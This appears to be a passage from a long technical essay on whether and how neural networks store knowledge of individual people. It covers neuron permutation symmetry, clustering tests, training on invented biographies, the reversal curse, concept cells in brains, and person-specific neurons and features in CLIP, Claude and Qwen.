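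This rules out isolated knowledge of Obama, but the knowledge could still be separable. A network could have a general procedure that predicts what a person does from the situation and a set of parameters for that person. The parameters could be separate even though the procedure uses everything the network knows about the world. However, they would be hard to identify from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which concerns AI agents, constructs two internal models that imply the same observations in one setting. When an outside intervention fixes one of the variables, the best decision is 1 under one model and 0 under the other. Similarly, a network could predict all of a politician's recorded speeches and still be wrong about what he would do in a situation he never faced.

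A predictor may also represent the same person in varying detail. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that a model will simulate the immediate surroundings of a text's author more faithfully than distant things with little causal influence on the text. The model would need to represent Obama in detail to predict a memoir he wrote, but in hardly any detail to predict a sports report that mentions he attended the match. If the network represents him only in as much detail as each text requires, researchers may find different representations of him depending on which text it is processing.

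The analysis gives an example of how particular facts and general expectations combine. Suppose a model learns that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. Knowing where he grew up changes which general knowledge is relevant, so the inference can't come from a store of facts about him alone.

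A model might predict well without containing recognisable people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a robot that has learned a huge model of the world from raw sensory input. As it watches a man soak lentils, a series of patterns identified only by number, such as "Pattern 957823", becomes active in its model. Some of these patterns may represent the man's deliberate actions, but they aren't labelled and are hard to find reliably. Byrnes contrasts this with a man typing at a keyboard, where the designers can give his keystrokes a separate input channel and so know which input is his.

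Chatbots have something like that channel for their users, because special markers show where a user's turn begins. They have none for Obama, who appears in speeches, news reports and jokes without any consistent mark. Byrnes's point is about labels, though, and a pattern with no label can still be separate from the others, but it is difficult for a researcher to find. *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes reading a human's values out of an AI's model of the world, which depends on locating the human there. The proposal says it is unclear "even in principle" how to identify all the computations in a neural world-model.

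The redundancy condition also fits ordinary objects poorly. In a comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a reader points out that one cannot tell from any single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog. The reply concedes that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. A weaker condition, that one can recognise the dog after removing any one atom, is too easy to meet. The reply also considers an intermediate condition, such as recognising the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms, but the obvious version fails for a code in which any 2% of the variables reveal the information and any smaller set reveals nothing.

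Information in a network could have the same form. Suppose two neurons are each on or off at random, and a politician is a Democrat exactly when one is on and the other is off. Neither neuron alone gives any information about his party, but the two together determine it. A researcher who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that the network doesn't represent the party.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues for the more hopeful view that an AI's knowledge of the world will form a module with recognisable parts. Many other components need to use that knowledge, so its concepts should have a consistent format, like messages between two programs. The post also reports evidence against this. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's answers reflected the change when it was asked about the Tower, but it didn't mention the Tower when the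 subject was Rome. If the model had kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have changed both kinds of answer. The post suggests that today's systems may be too weak to need a unified module, or that they have one researchers haven't recognised. Either could be true, but having both explanations available makes it hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis.

### Position within a layer

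Even if a network does keep people separate, they need not be in separate places in the ordinary sense. Consider a layer of three neurons with a single input x. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by its outgoing weight. The layer's output is the sum. For x = 3:

| Neuron | Incoming weight | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
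|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The output is 6 + 0 + 9 = 15. If someone rearranges the neurons as C, A, B and moves each neuron's weights along with it, the sum becomes 9 + 6 + 0, which is still 15. The same is true for every other x, since the order of a sum doesn't matter. (Moving the neurons but leaving the outgoing weights behind would change the output to 27.)

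The neurons in a transformer layer can be put in any order, with their connections intact, without changing how the network behaves. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, the number of possible orders is about 62,000 digits long, and training does not favour any of them. "Neuron 4,012 in layer 20" therefore identifies a neuron in one particular copy of a network, but the number has no further meaning, and if neuron 4,013 responds to Obama as well, that is a coincidence. Position matters in a brain because long connections take up space and energy, whereas every neuron in a transformer layer reads from and writes to the same stream regardless of its position.

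Depth is one of the kinds of position that reordering doesn't change, because the layers run in a fixed sequence. Layer 10 can use what layer 5 added to the stream, but not the reverse. So a claim that the network has identified Obama by layer 10 means the same thing in every reordered copy.

Token position is also meaningful because, in a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "Barack" can't depend on the "Obama" that follows. If a prompt begins with his full name, the network can first combine the two names at the surname, and the fact about his wife must be available by the last token of the prompt.

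Information travels between those two points through particular attention heads and neurons. Reordering these units changes their index numbers but not their connections. So it makes sense to ask whether information about Obama's birthplace and information about his marriage pass through the same heads, even though a head's place in the order means nothing.

A subspace is a set of directions. Reordering the neurons of a layer shuffles the entries of every activation vector in the same way, so the angles between vectors don't change. An engineer could also rotate all the axes of the residual stream at once and get the same outputs by adjusting every matrix and normalisation step to match. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no special status. The weights that write to a subspace and read from it distinguish it from other subspaces.

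Knowledge of a person could be local in one of these respects and spread out in another. For instance, the network might assemble its description of someone at one token and within a few layers, but use thousands of neurons that it also uses for everyone else. The three notions of localisation defined earlier can each apply to a layer, a token, a path or a subspace, but none can depend on which neurons are next to each other.

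### Tests for clusters

Connections survive reordering, so they offer another way to define a region. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated image classifiers as graphs. In the simplest networks they studied, each neuron is a point, and the size of a weight is the strength of the link between two neurons. An algorithm then divides the neurons into 12 groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. The score for a division is

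n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of links leaving group i) / (total link weight of the neurons in group i)

If a group's neurons have a total link weight of 100 and 20 of it leads outside the group, the group adds 0.2 to the score. A lower score means better-separated groups. Before training, networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4, or about 0.86 per group, so on average about 86% of a group's link weight led outside it.

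Trained networks usually scored lower than untrained ones. But any uneven set of weights produces some clusters, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the real network with its shuffled versions. The result depended on the architecture and the training. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reliably had clearer clusters than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained on simpler images usually had clusters no clearer than those of their shuffled versions, unless training included both dropout (switching off random neurons) and pruning (removing small weights). *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same test, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

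One of Filan and colleagues' experiments comes close to the question about people. Using pairs of small images placed side by side, they trained some networks to identify the class that both images shared, and others to give the last digit of the sum of two unrelated images' class numbers. The second task favors processing the halves separately before combining them. Compared with their shuffled versions, networks trained on the second task had clearer clusters than those trained on the first, although their raw clustering scores were no better.

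People in ordinary text resemble a mixture of two datasets more than they resemble these halves, since most sentences about Obama don't require a simultaneous calculation about Merkel. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on a simple mixture, the results were ambiguous. They also found that adding a penalty during training made a small network more clustered with little loss of accuracy, so a cleaner division was possible that ordinary training hadn't produced.

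These networks classify images. The test uses only their weights, so it can't show whether a cluster of neurons corresponds to a person, a kind of object or nothing recognisable. It would also be harder to apply to a transformer, because the residual stream carries each layer's output to every later layer.

Sparse autoencoders allow a similar test on features instead of neurons. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li and colleagues studied whether features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. At a coarse scale they do, far more than they would if the directions were random, and the features for mathematics and code form a distinct "lobe". Closeness here is the angle between two directions, so reordering doesn't affect it. But that lobe covers whole subjects. The equivalent for people might be a region for biography or politics, and Obama's features could be divided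 between the two.

Researchers can also make position within a layer meaningful by training for it. TopoLM is a transformer language model whose units have positions on a two-dimensional sheet. It is trained both to predict the next token, as usual, and to make nearby units respond alike. Shuffling the units would leave its predictions unchanged but worsen its score on the second objective. TopoLM's units form clusters for recognisable categories of language. The same objective should bring together units that respond to one person, provided they are active in the same texts. But any one person is rare in training text, so the effect would probably be much weaker than it is for grammar or subject matter.

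## Networks trained on invented people

Outsiders can rarely check how often a commercial language model has read about Obama's birthplace, or in what words. If the model answers a question about it correctly, it may have drawn the answer from a biography, or it may have seen the same question and answer on a quiz page. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by inventing people and training a network on text about them. They then know every fact about every person, how often and in what form the network saw it, and which facts follow from others. (Benchmarks for erasing people from a network use invented authors partly for this reason.)

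### One node per person, or six units for everyone

The approach is older than language models. *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics* (McClelland, 1981) describes a network, wired by hand, that represents 27 invented members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has one node for each member and one for each property, such as being in one's twenties or working as a burglar. Two-way links join each member's node to the nodes for his properties. Nodes for mutually exclusive properties, such as different ages, inhibit one another, as do the members' nodes. Everything the network stores about Lance, a Jet, is in one node and its six links to the nodes for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation.

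The network can produce a description of a typical Jet, although it doesn't store one. When McClelland activated the "Jet" node, it excited the nodes of all 15 Jets, which in turn excited the nodes for their properties. The most common properties became the most active: in his twenties, educated to junior high school, and single. Each of these properties belongs to nine Jets, but no Jet has all three.

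The network can also fill in a missing fact. McClelland removed the link between Lance and "burglar" and then activated Lance's name. Lance's other properties excited the nodes for John, Jim and George, who share most of those properties. All three are burglars, so "burglar" became active too. "Divorced" also became partly active, although Lance is married, because Jim and George are divorced. Strengthening the inhibition between members from 0.03 to 0.05 stopped both effects.

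Partial pooling predicts this pull towards similar people, but here it occurs in a network that stores every person separately. The general knowledge exists only while the network is answering. So if a language model attributes typical traits to obscure people, those errors alone don't show that it stores a description of the typical person.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with 12 members and a family tree of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to activate the output units for Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked any two people as alike. But all 24 input units fed into the same six units, so the network had to develop its own way of representing everyone with those six.

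The trees contain 104 facts of this kind, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them. One of the six units came to distinguish mainly between the English and the Italians, another between the three generations, and a third between the branches of the family, although the inputs included none of these properties. None of the units represented a person's sex, probably because the network didn't need it to answer the questions. A word such as "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, and the sex of the person in the question adds nothing.

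It then answered all four remaining questions correctly in one run and three of the four in another. The test was small, but it was not easy. The person in each question had never appeared together with the right answer in training, so a network that had only learned which names occur together would have given a different person as the answer.

When a question is about Colin, the network uses the six weights from his input unit to the shared units. These weights are his coordinates in the formula for h(p). When he is the answer, it uses six different weights, which lead into his output unit. Going by the connections Hinton describes, 288 of the network's 576 weights are specific to particular people and 288 are shared by everyone. Deleting the nationality unit would probably disturb the answers about all 24 people, whereas deleting Lance's node from McClelland's network would remove what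 it stores about Lance and hardly change its answers about the typical Jet.

A family tree suits this kind of description because most of its relationships follow from a few others. Recent datasets of invented people are far larger, and few if any of the facts in them follow from others.

### How a fact becomes attached to a name

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the employer's home city. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In a second version, the language model Llama wrote more natural biographies from the same facts.

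Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers from scratch on these biographies and tested them with questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The training data included all the biographies but questions and answers about only half of the people, and the test questions were about the other half. When training mixed biographies and questions from the start, the networks answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly for the template biographies and 77.7% for those written by Llama.

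Networks trained on template biographies first and on questions only afterwards answered 9.7% of the questions correctly, even though they could complete the biographies almost perfectly. A network more than five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way.

A network can learn to predict Anya's employer without linking it to her name. Her biography always mentions the employer fifth, after her birth date, birth city, university and major. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, there are 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city are enough to identify more than 99% of them. The network can attach "Meta" to these earlier details and predict it just as well in training. But a question that gives only her name doesn't include those details. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were the only attribute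 the network recalled with much success, at 33%.

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation by training linear probes to read each attribute from the network's last layer at six points in a biography, each just before an attribute. When the network had been trained on one biography per person, with the attributes in a fixed order, the probes identified the first token of the employer's name only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the point immediately before the name, where they were almost always right.

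Varied retelling changed this. The table gives the accuracy on test questions for different sets of template biographies, with questions always coming after biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording in the standard order | 41% |
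| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

If Anya has five biographies that give her details in different orders, her employer sometimes comes before her birth date and sometimes after it. Her name is the only clue present every time, so only attaching the employer to the name works for all five. A single shuffled biography doesn't have this effect, because each person still has only one order. After the network was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly at the first of the six points, before the biography had stated any of them. A second set of probes received only the person's name, and their accuracy closely tracked the network's accuracy on questions.

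In the terms of the first section, this is representational localisation at the end of the name. It doesn't identify the weights that hold the facts, and the probing also involved small adjustments to the network's input vectors. But the classifiers are linear and were trained on only half of the people. They can succeed on the rest only if the network represents "works for Meta" in much the same way for every employee. So the network seems to use shared directions for attribute values, even when the attributes are drawn at random.

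A person's city of work, the only attribute that depends on another, was the hardest to extract in the template data. A network can learn once that Meta is in Menlo Park and use that fact for every Meta employee, so it tends to attach the city to the company instead of to the person. This takes 263 associations, one per company, rather than 100,000, one per person. Answering a question about Anya's city of work then requires two steps, finding her employer and then the employer's city.

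Networks also link facts that have no real connection. Allen-Zhu and Li made a version of the data in which the birth city always came after the birth date, while the order of the other facts varied. The probes became much better at reading the city once the date had appeared, and this dependence weakened but didn't disappear when each person had five biographies. A researcher looking only at the network's internal links could not tell whether two facts are related in the world or just appear together in the text.

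*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a March 2026 follow-up by Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, supports this account. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people. The model answered 74.7% of the test questions correctly when biographies and questions were mixed in training, and 35.9% when the questions came after the biographies. In the second case, accuracy fell with distance from the name, from 78.9% for the birth date, which came first, to 16.4% for the employer, which came fifth.

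Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear readout on the model's activations for questions and applied it to its activations for biographies. In the two-stage model, the readout for a person's job transferred poorly to full biographies. It transferred much better to a single sentence about the job. The main obstacle was therefore the amount of text before the fact, and the difference between a statement and a question mattered little. (The paper has not had peer review.)

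### Why well-covered people help the others

Some real people are written about much more than others. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the celebrities, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 kept one shuffled biography each. All the training questions were about the celebrities, yet accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With the biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the network now also encoded facts about the original people at their names.

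The program drew each person's employer at random, so a celebrity's employer gives no information about anyone else's. The network must therefore have learned a way of storing facts from the celebrities and applied it to everyone else, attaching whatever a biography states to the name at its start. Like the procedure for "wife of", this method belongs to the shared model of people but involves no knowledge of what people are like.

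The habit is also fairly specific to the form of the text. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia articles and books, which describe many real people, the network still did badly on the invented people. The celebrity biographies helped less when the other biographies kept a fixed sentence order, or repeated the full name in every sentence while the celebrity biographies didn't.

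Mixed training may work for a similar reason. A question about Anya's birth city gives only her name, so answering it requires associating the city with her name. Allen-Zhu and Li observed that the network first learned the answers for the people in the training questions, then became better at their biographies, and only later could answer questions about other people.

### The order of learning

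If a network has a shared part and a part for each person, it might learn them at different times. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *How do language models learn facts?* by following networks through training on a similar dataset. They made all six attributes independent and composed a new biography every time a person appeared. Their baseline was an ideal predictor that has the frequency of every value but no information about any individual. Each attribute has between 100 and about 74,000 possible values, and the predictor's uncertainty averages about 9.8 bits per attribute.

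The networks reached this baseline quickly. They then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and only afterwards began to learn facts about individuals. The same three phases appeared in networks of different sizes, and in one that used a recurrent mechanism instead of attention.

During the plateau, the network's attention shifts to the person's name. In the first thousand steps of training, a network about to predict a birthplace attends instead to words such as "is a native of", which indicate the kind of answer but not whose birthplace it is. Zucchet and colleagues saved a network's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at several stages of training. They then trained a new network from the start but made it use the saved patterns. With patterns from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau.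 Patterns from the first thousand steps were worse than those of an untrained network.

So the networks learned the common values first, then where in the text to find the person, and individual facts last. The first two are the same for everyone. In a further experiment, networks trained on a small subset of the people and then on everyone stored more facts by the end than networks trained on everyone throughout. The attention patterns learned from the subset carried over to the other people, although the subset's facts were useless for them. Zucchet and colleagues consider this a partial explanation of the celebrity effect, since people who appear often help the network get through the plateau sooner.

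Training on some people more often than others can shorten the plateau, but it leaves less time for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues made the person in position i of a list appear with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the first of 64,000 people appears about 2,300 times as often as the last. The network then learns the rarest people slowly, so the best α for the network's final knowledge depended on the length of training and the number of people.

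When the networks started to learn individual facts, they also started to give confident wrong answers about people who had never appeared in training, though they were less confident about these people than about those they had learned. The right response to an unknown name is the population distribution. The networks had matched that distribution throughout the plateau, but they evidently didn't keep it as a default for unknown names. This complicates using unfamiliar names to measure a network's general knowledge, as in the baseline from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. A single unfamiliar name may produce an arbitrary guess, and averaging over several names only partly removes the problem.

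The attention and MLP layers also responded differently to further training. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a network on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed. A toy network with one MLP layer and no attention reproduced the main features of the collapse, which suggests that the damage was in the MLP layers. Facts about unrelated people probably share weights, since learning about new people wouldn't need to disturb the old facts if each person had a separate set of MLP neurons. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training reduced the eventual loss of accuracy but didn't prevent the initial drop.

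### Records that work in one direction

In McClelland's network, activating "burglar" and "in his twenties" leads to Lance as easily as activating "Lance" leads to his properties. Language models don't store people this way. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each order had 30 facts, and each fact was worded 30 ways.

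| What the training text gave first | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| The description | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the largest version of GPT-3. When given the description of someone whose name had always come first in training, the models also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the dataset, so the tests found no trace of the fact when going from description to name. Larger models, more rewording and a larger dataset didn't help.

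Berglund and colleagues also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help either. In the celebrity experiment, however, a way of storing facts had spread from one group of people to another. The two experiments differ in scale and in whether the network was already trained, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a way of storing facts doesn't always spread.

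Training on a sentence about Daphne Barrington adjusts the weights so that the network produces the film's title when given her name, but it doesn't require the network to produce her name when given the title. Hinton's network similarly used one set of weights for Colin in the question and another for Colin as the answer. It could fill in only the last of the three terms, and Hinton wrote that he would have preferred a network that could fill in any of them.

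The record of a person therefore resembles a dictionary entry more than a node with links, because it is easy to find by the person's name and hard to find by a description. A marriage may need two entries, one under each spouse's name. In a 2023 test on real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. That test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data the model was trained on, and later training may have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models without such later training showed the same asymmetry.

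The limit applies to facts about people that are stored in a model's weights. If the statement about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt, a model can easily reverse it by applying its general knowledge that the director of a film is the person who directed it. It doesn't apply that knowledge when training stores the statement in its weights.

The training method can affect how a network stores a fact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. The models became much better at answering reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing passages, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

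Training a network to fill in gaps doesn't always solve the problem, however. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network in the style of BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. It did well on birth dates and majors but badly on attributes such as birth cities. It could predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" that followed, so it didn't have to connect the city with the person.

### What independent attributes leave out

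Making the attributes independent makes these experiments easier to interpret, but it also removes most of what a network could learn about people in general. In the dataset of Zucchet and colleagues, a person's six attributes contain about 59 bits of information, none of which can be predicted from the rest or from other people. The network can learn which cities and companies exist, how a biography reads and where to look for the name, but not that diplomats tend to speak several languages or that people often work near where they studied, because the invented people don't follow such patterns.

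As the compression argument implies, a network trained on these biographies would not benefit from directions along which several traits vary together. Failing to find such directions there would therefore not be evidence about networks trained on real text. Hinton's families have the opposite limitation. The facts about them are so closely related that almost nothing is peculiar to one person, so his network never had to store an arbitrary personal fact such as a birthday.

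A more informative population would have both kinds of fact. A program could give each invented person a few hidden coordinates, derive most traits from those with some noise, and draw birthdays and spouses independently. It could also vary the number of biographies per person and leave some traits out. None of the experiments described here does this. If a network trained on these biographies predicted the missing traits from similar people, that would show that it pools information. But McClelland's network makes the same kind of prediction about Lance using only separate records, so researchers would still have to look inside the trained network to learn whether the hidden coordinates had become directions in it.

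## Neurons and features that respond to one person

The simplest thing to look for inside a network is a single unit that responds to only one person. McClelland built his network with one such unit for each gang member. Neuroscientists have long disputed whether brains have such units, and researchers who look for them in artificial networks have borrowed terms from that dispute.

### Concept cells and face coordinates

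A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds only to one's own grandmother. Lettvin coined the term. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga finds similar ideas in the work of James, Konorski and Barlow. The best-known evidence comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), a study of eight epilepsy patients. Doctors had implanted electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where the seizures began.

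Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In later sessions, the researchers showed several different pictures of whatever had produced a response. They recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a small group that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing. For 38 of those 51, the thing was a person. One unit responded to every photograph of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A unit that responded to the Sydney Opera House also responded to the Baha'i Temple, which that patient had mistaken for the opera house.

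Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each person has one neuron. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. The researchers also argued that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each unit responds to several people or things. Suppose that a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and that each unit responds to exactly one. An average session had 47 recorded units, so 94 pictures should match about 47 × 94 / 10,000 = 0.4 of them. The actual average was 2.4 units with consistent responses, though part of the excess may come from choosing some of the pictures after interviews with the patients. Researchers from the same group stated their conclusion in the title of a later paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

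The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers took such findings as support for grandmother cells. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, reply that his view of distributed representation is too narrow. A distributed code can include units that respond to very few things, so a selective neuron doesn't prove that one person is stored there. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers another objection, that a brain has too few neurons for everything it might experience. He says the theory was only ever about familiar items, not faces seen for the first time. Likewise, a language model could have a neuron for Obama, but not one reserved for someone who appears only in a prompt.

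Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found a code that works for unfamiliar faces too. They showed macaques faces generated from 50 coordinates for shape and appearance, and recorded neurons in areas of the brain that respond to faces. A typical neuron's firing rate was roughly

rate = b + w · c

where c is the list of the face's coordinates, w is the neuron's preferred direction and b is a constant. Two very different faces produced about the same response if they had the same position along w. No single neuron identified a face, but about 200 of them together were enough to reconstruct it. This is the average-plus-coordinates formula for people, applied to faces. A brain could use both codes, with coordinates for perceiving any face and more selective neurons for remembering familiar people.

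### Person neurons in CLIP and famous people in Claude

Artificial networks also have units like the Halle Berry neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with captions. Some neurons in the image-processing half of CLIP responded to photographs of a famous person, drawings of them and images of their written name. The neuron for Donald Trump also responded to his campaign slogans and, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence, so it was closer to a detector for the subject of Trump than for the man himself.

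Versions of CLIP differed in which people they had neurons for. They were more likely to have a neuron for someone who appeared often in the training data, and Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found one in every version they examined.

In language models, researchers have more often looked for individual people among the features of sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and the largest had about 34 million features. Some features responded to individual famous people, such as Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. The rarer a concept was in text, the less likely it was to have its own feature, and larger autoencoders covered rarer concepts. For example, Claude could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only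 about 60% of them.

This pattern arises because a feature reduces the autoencoder's error only on texts where it is active. If Einstein appears 10,000 times in the autoencoder's training text and an obscure chemist appears twice, a feature for Einstein reduces the total error far more than a feature for the chemist. The autoencoder will probably represent the chemist with general features, such as "chemist" and "Norwegian", even if the model's own activations include something specific to her. A list of the people who have features therefore partly reflects how often each person appears in the autoencoder's training text.

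### Entity cells in language models

Yona and colleagues searched instead for single neurons, which are part of the network regardless of what dictionary a researcher trains. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, including 48 people, 82 places and many films. For each entity, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

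They first put each neuron's activation a on a common scale, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 general prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They then scored how strongly and steadily the neuron responded to the entity across prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest S became the candidate "entity cell" for that entity.

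This score doesn't measure whether a neuron responds more strongly to Trump than to other people. A neuron that responded equally to every name could score well for all of them, because the general prompts don't focus on names. The score can also rank a neuron with a weak response above one with a strong response. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron with z values of 20 and 24 would score 242, while one with values of 3.00 and 3.02 would score 906. The model has more than half a million MLP neurons, so some will have values this close by chance. The ranking therefore only suggests candidates, and testing whether they matter requires changing their activations.

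The clearest results came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, which contain 21% of the neurons in the 28-layer model. Yona and colleagues stress that the architecture doesn't impose this, but their score may indirectly favour early layers. In layer 0, the vector at "Trump" contains very little information from the words before it, so "origin" and "role" can hardly change it. A neuron in layer 20 that responded to Trump just as strongly might vary more with the prompt and therefore score lower.

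#### Suppressing a neuron

To test whether a candidate neuron mattered, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a number that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, the score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for facts about Trump only fell to 0.996, and the model still wrote fluently. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test based on this effect, including those for 26 of the 48 people (54%) and 68% of the places. The neurons for Al Gore and Billy Joel passed, but those for people as famous as George Washington, Elizabeth II and Mark Twain did not.

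Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the neurons are necessary. However, multiplying a neuron's output by −3 does more than silence it. Suppose four neurons each add one unit to the stream along the same "Obama" direction. Silencing one leaves three units, which may be enough for later layers. Multiplying its output by −3 leaves 3 − 3 = 0, which also cancels the signal from the other three. A large effect at −3 shows that the neuron writes along a direction that matters for Obama, but other neurons may write there too.

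#### Activating a neuron

The injection test asks whether one neuron can supply a person whom the prompt never names. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" In the layer of the candidate neuron, they overwrote the vector at X with an average over entities. They then set the neuron's activation to

m + k × (v − m)

where m is its average value, v is its value when the prompt names Obama, and k is a strength. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

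The model correctly answered 109 of the 262 questions about entities that had passed the suppression test when given the real name. On those 109, activating the matching neuron succeeded 63.3% of the time. The average vector alone succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did activating a different entity's neuron. Using several of an entity's top neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

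This looks very like the formula for a person, with the average as μ and one further term that turns it into Obama. The result supports the idea that later layers can recover facts about him from a common starting point plus something specific to him. But the starting point is an average over entities that include cities and films, so the result isn't evidence for a model of people in particular. Yona and colleagues also point out that the test moves the model from an average entity towards a specific one rather than building an entity from nothing. The average may supply the general information that X is a named thing with facts attached, so the neuron doesn't have to provide it.

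The test also doesn't distinguish coordinates from a separate record. The vector that the Obama neuron adds to the stream could be a sum of shared directions, such as "American" and "politician", plus a component specific to Obama. It could equally be an arbitrary label that later layers associate with his nationality, his party and Michelle. A single neuron could add either kind of vector. To tell them apart, a researcher could compare the output vectors of neurons for different politicians. If the vectors had large components in common, and removing those components changed the answers about all of the politicians, the neurons would be writing coordinates.

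#### How far the result goes

The scoring was generous because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, from k = 1 to k = 200, and reported the best result. Setting k = 1 gives the neuron its natural value for Obama, and k = 200 moves it 200 times as far from its average, which no normal text would do. They acknowledge that using one strength for all entities would probably give lower figures. The scoring was also generous because it checked only the first token. If the correct answer is New York, "New" counts as a success, though the model might have continued with "Orleans".

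Another problem is that the neuron might simply raise the probability of every word associated with Obama, including "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic". The correct word could then be among the model's top five guesses even if the model had not selected the right fact for the question. The changes that Chen, Yu and colleagues transferred between questions had much the same problem on small models.

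These neurons may also respond to words rather than people. Six of the 26 people who passed are listed as David, Francis, Jacob, Paul, Peter and Prince. A prompt such as "The role of Paul" doesn't specify the apostle, so the top neuron could simply detect the word "Paul". Three pairs of entities share a top neuron, and the names in each pair end in the same word: Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen passed the suppression test for Troy but failed it for Helen, as one might expect if it responded to the city's name.

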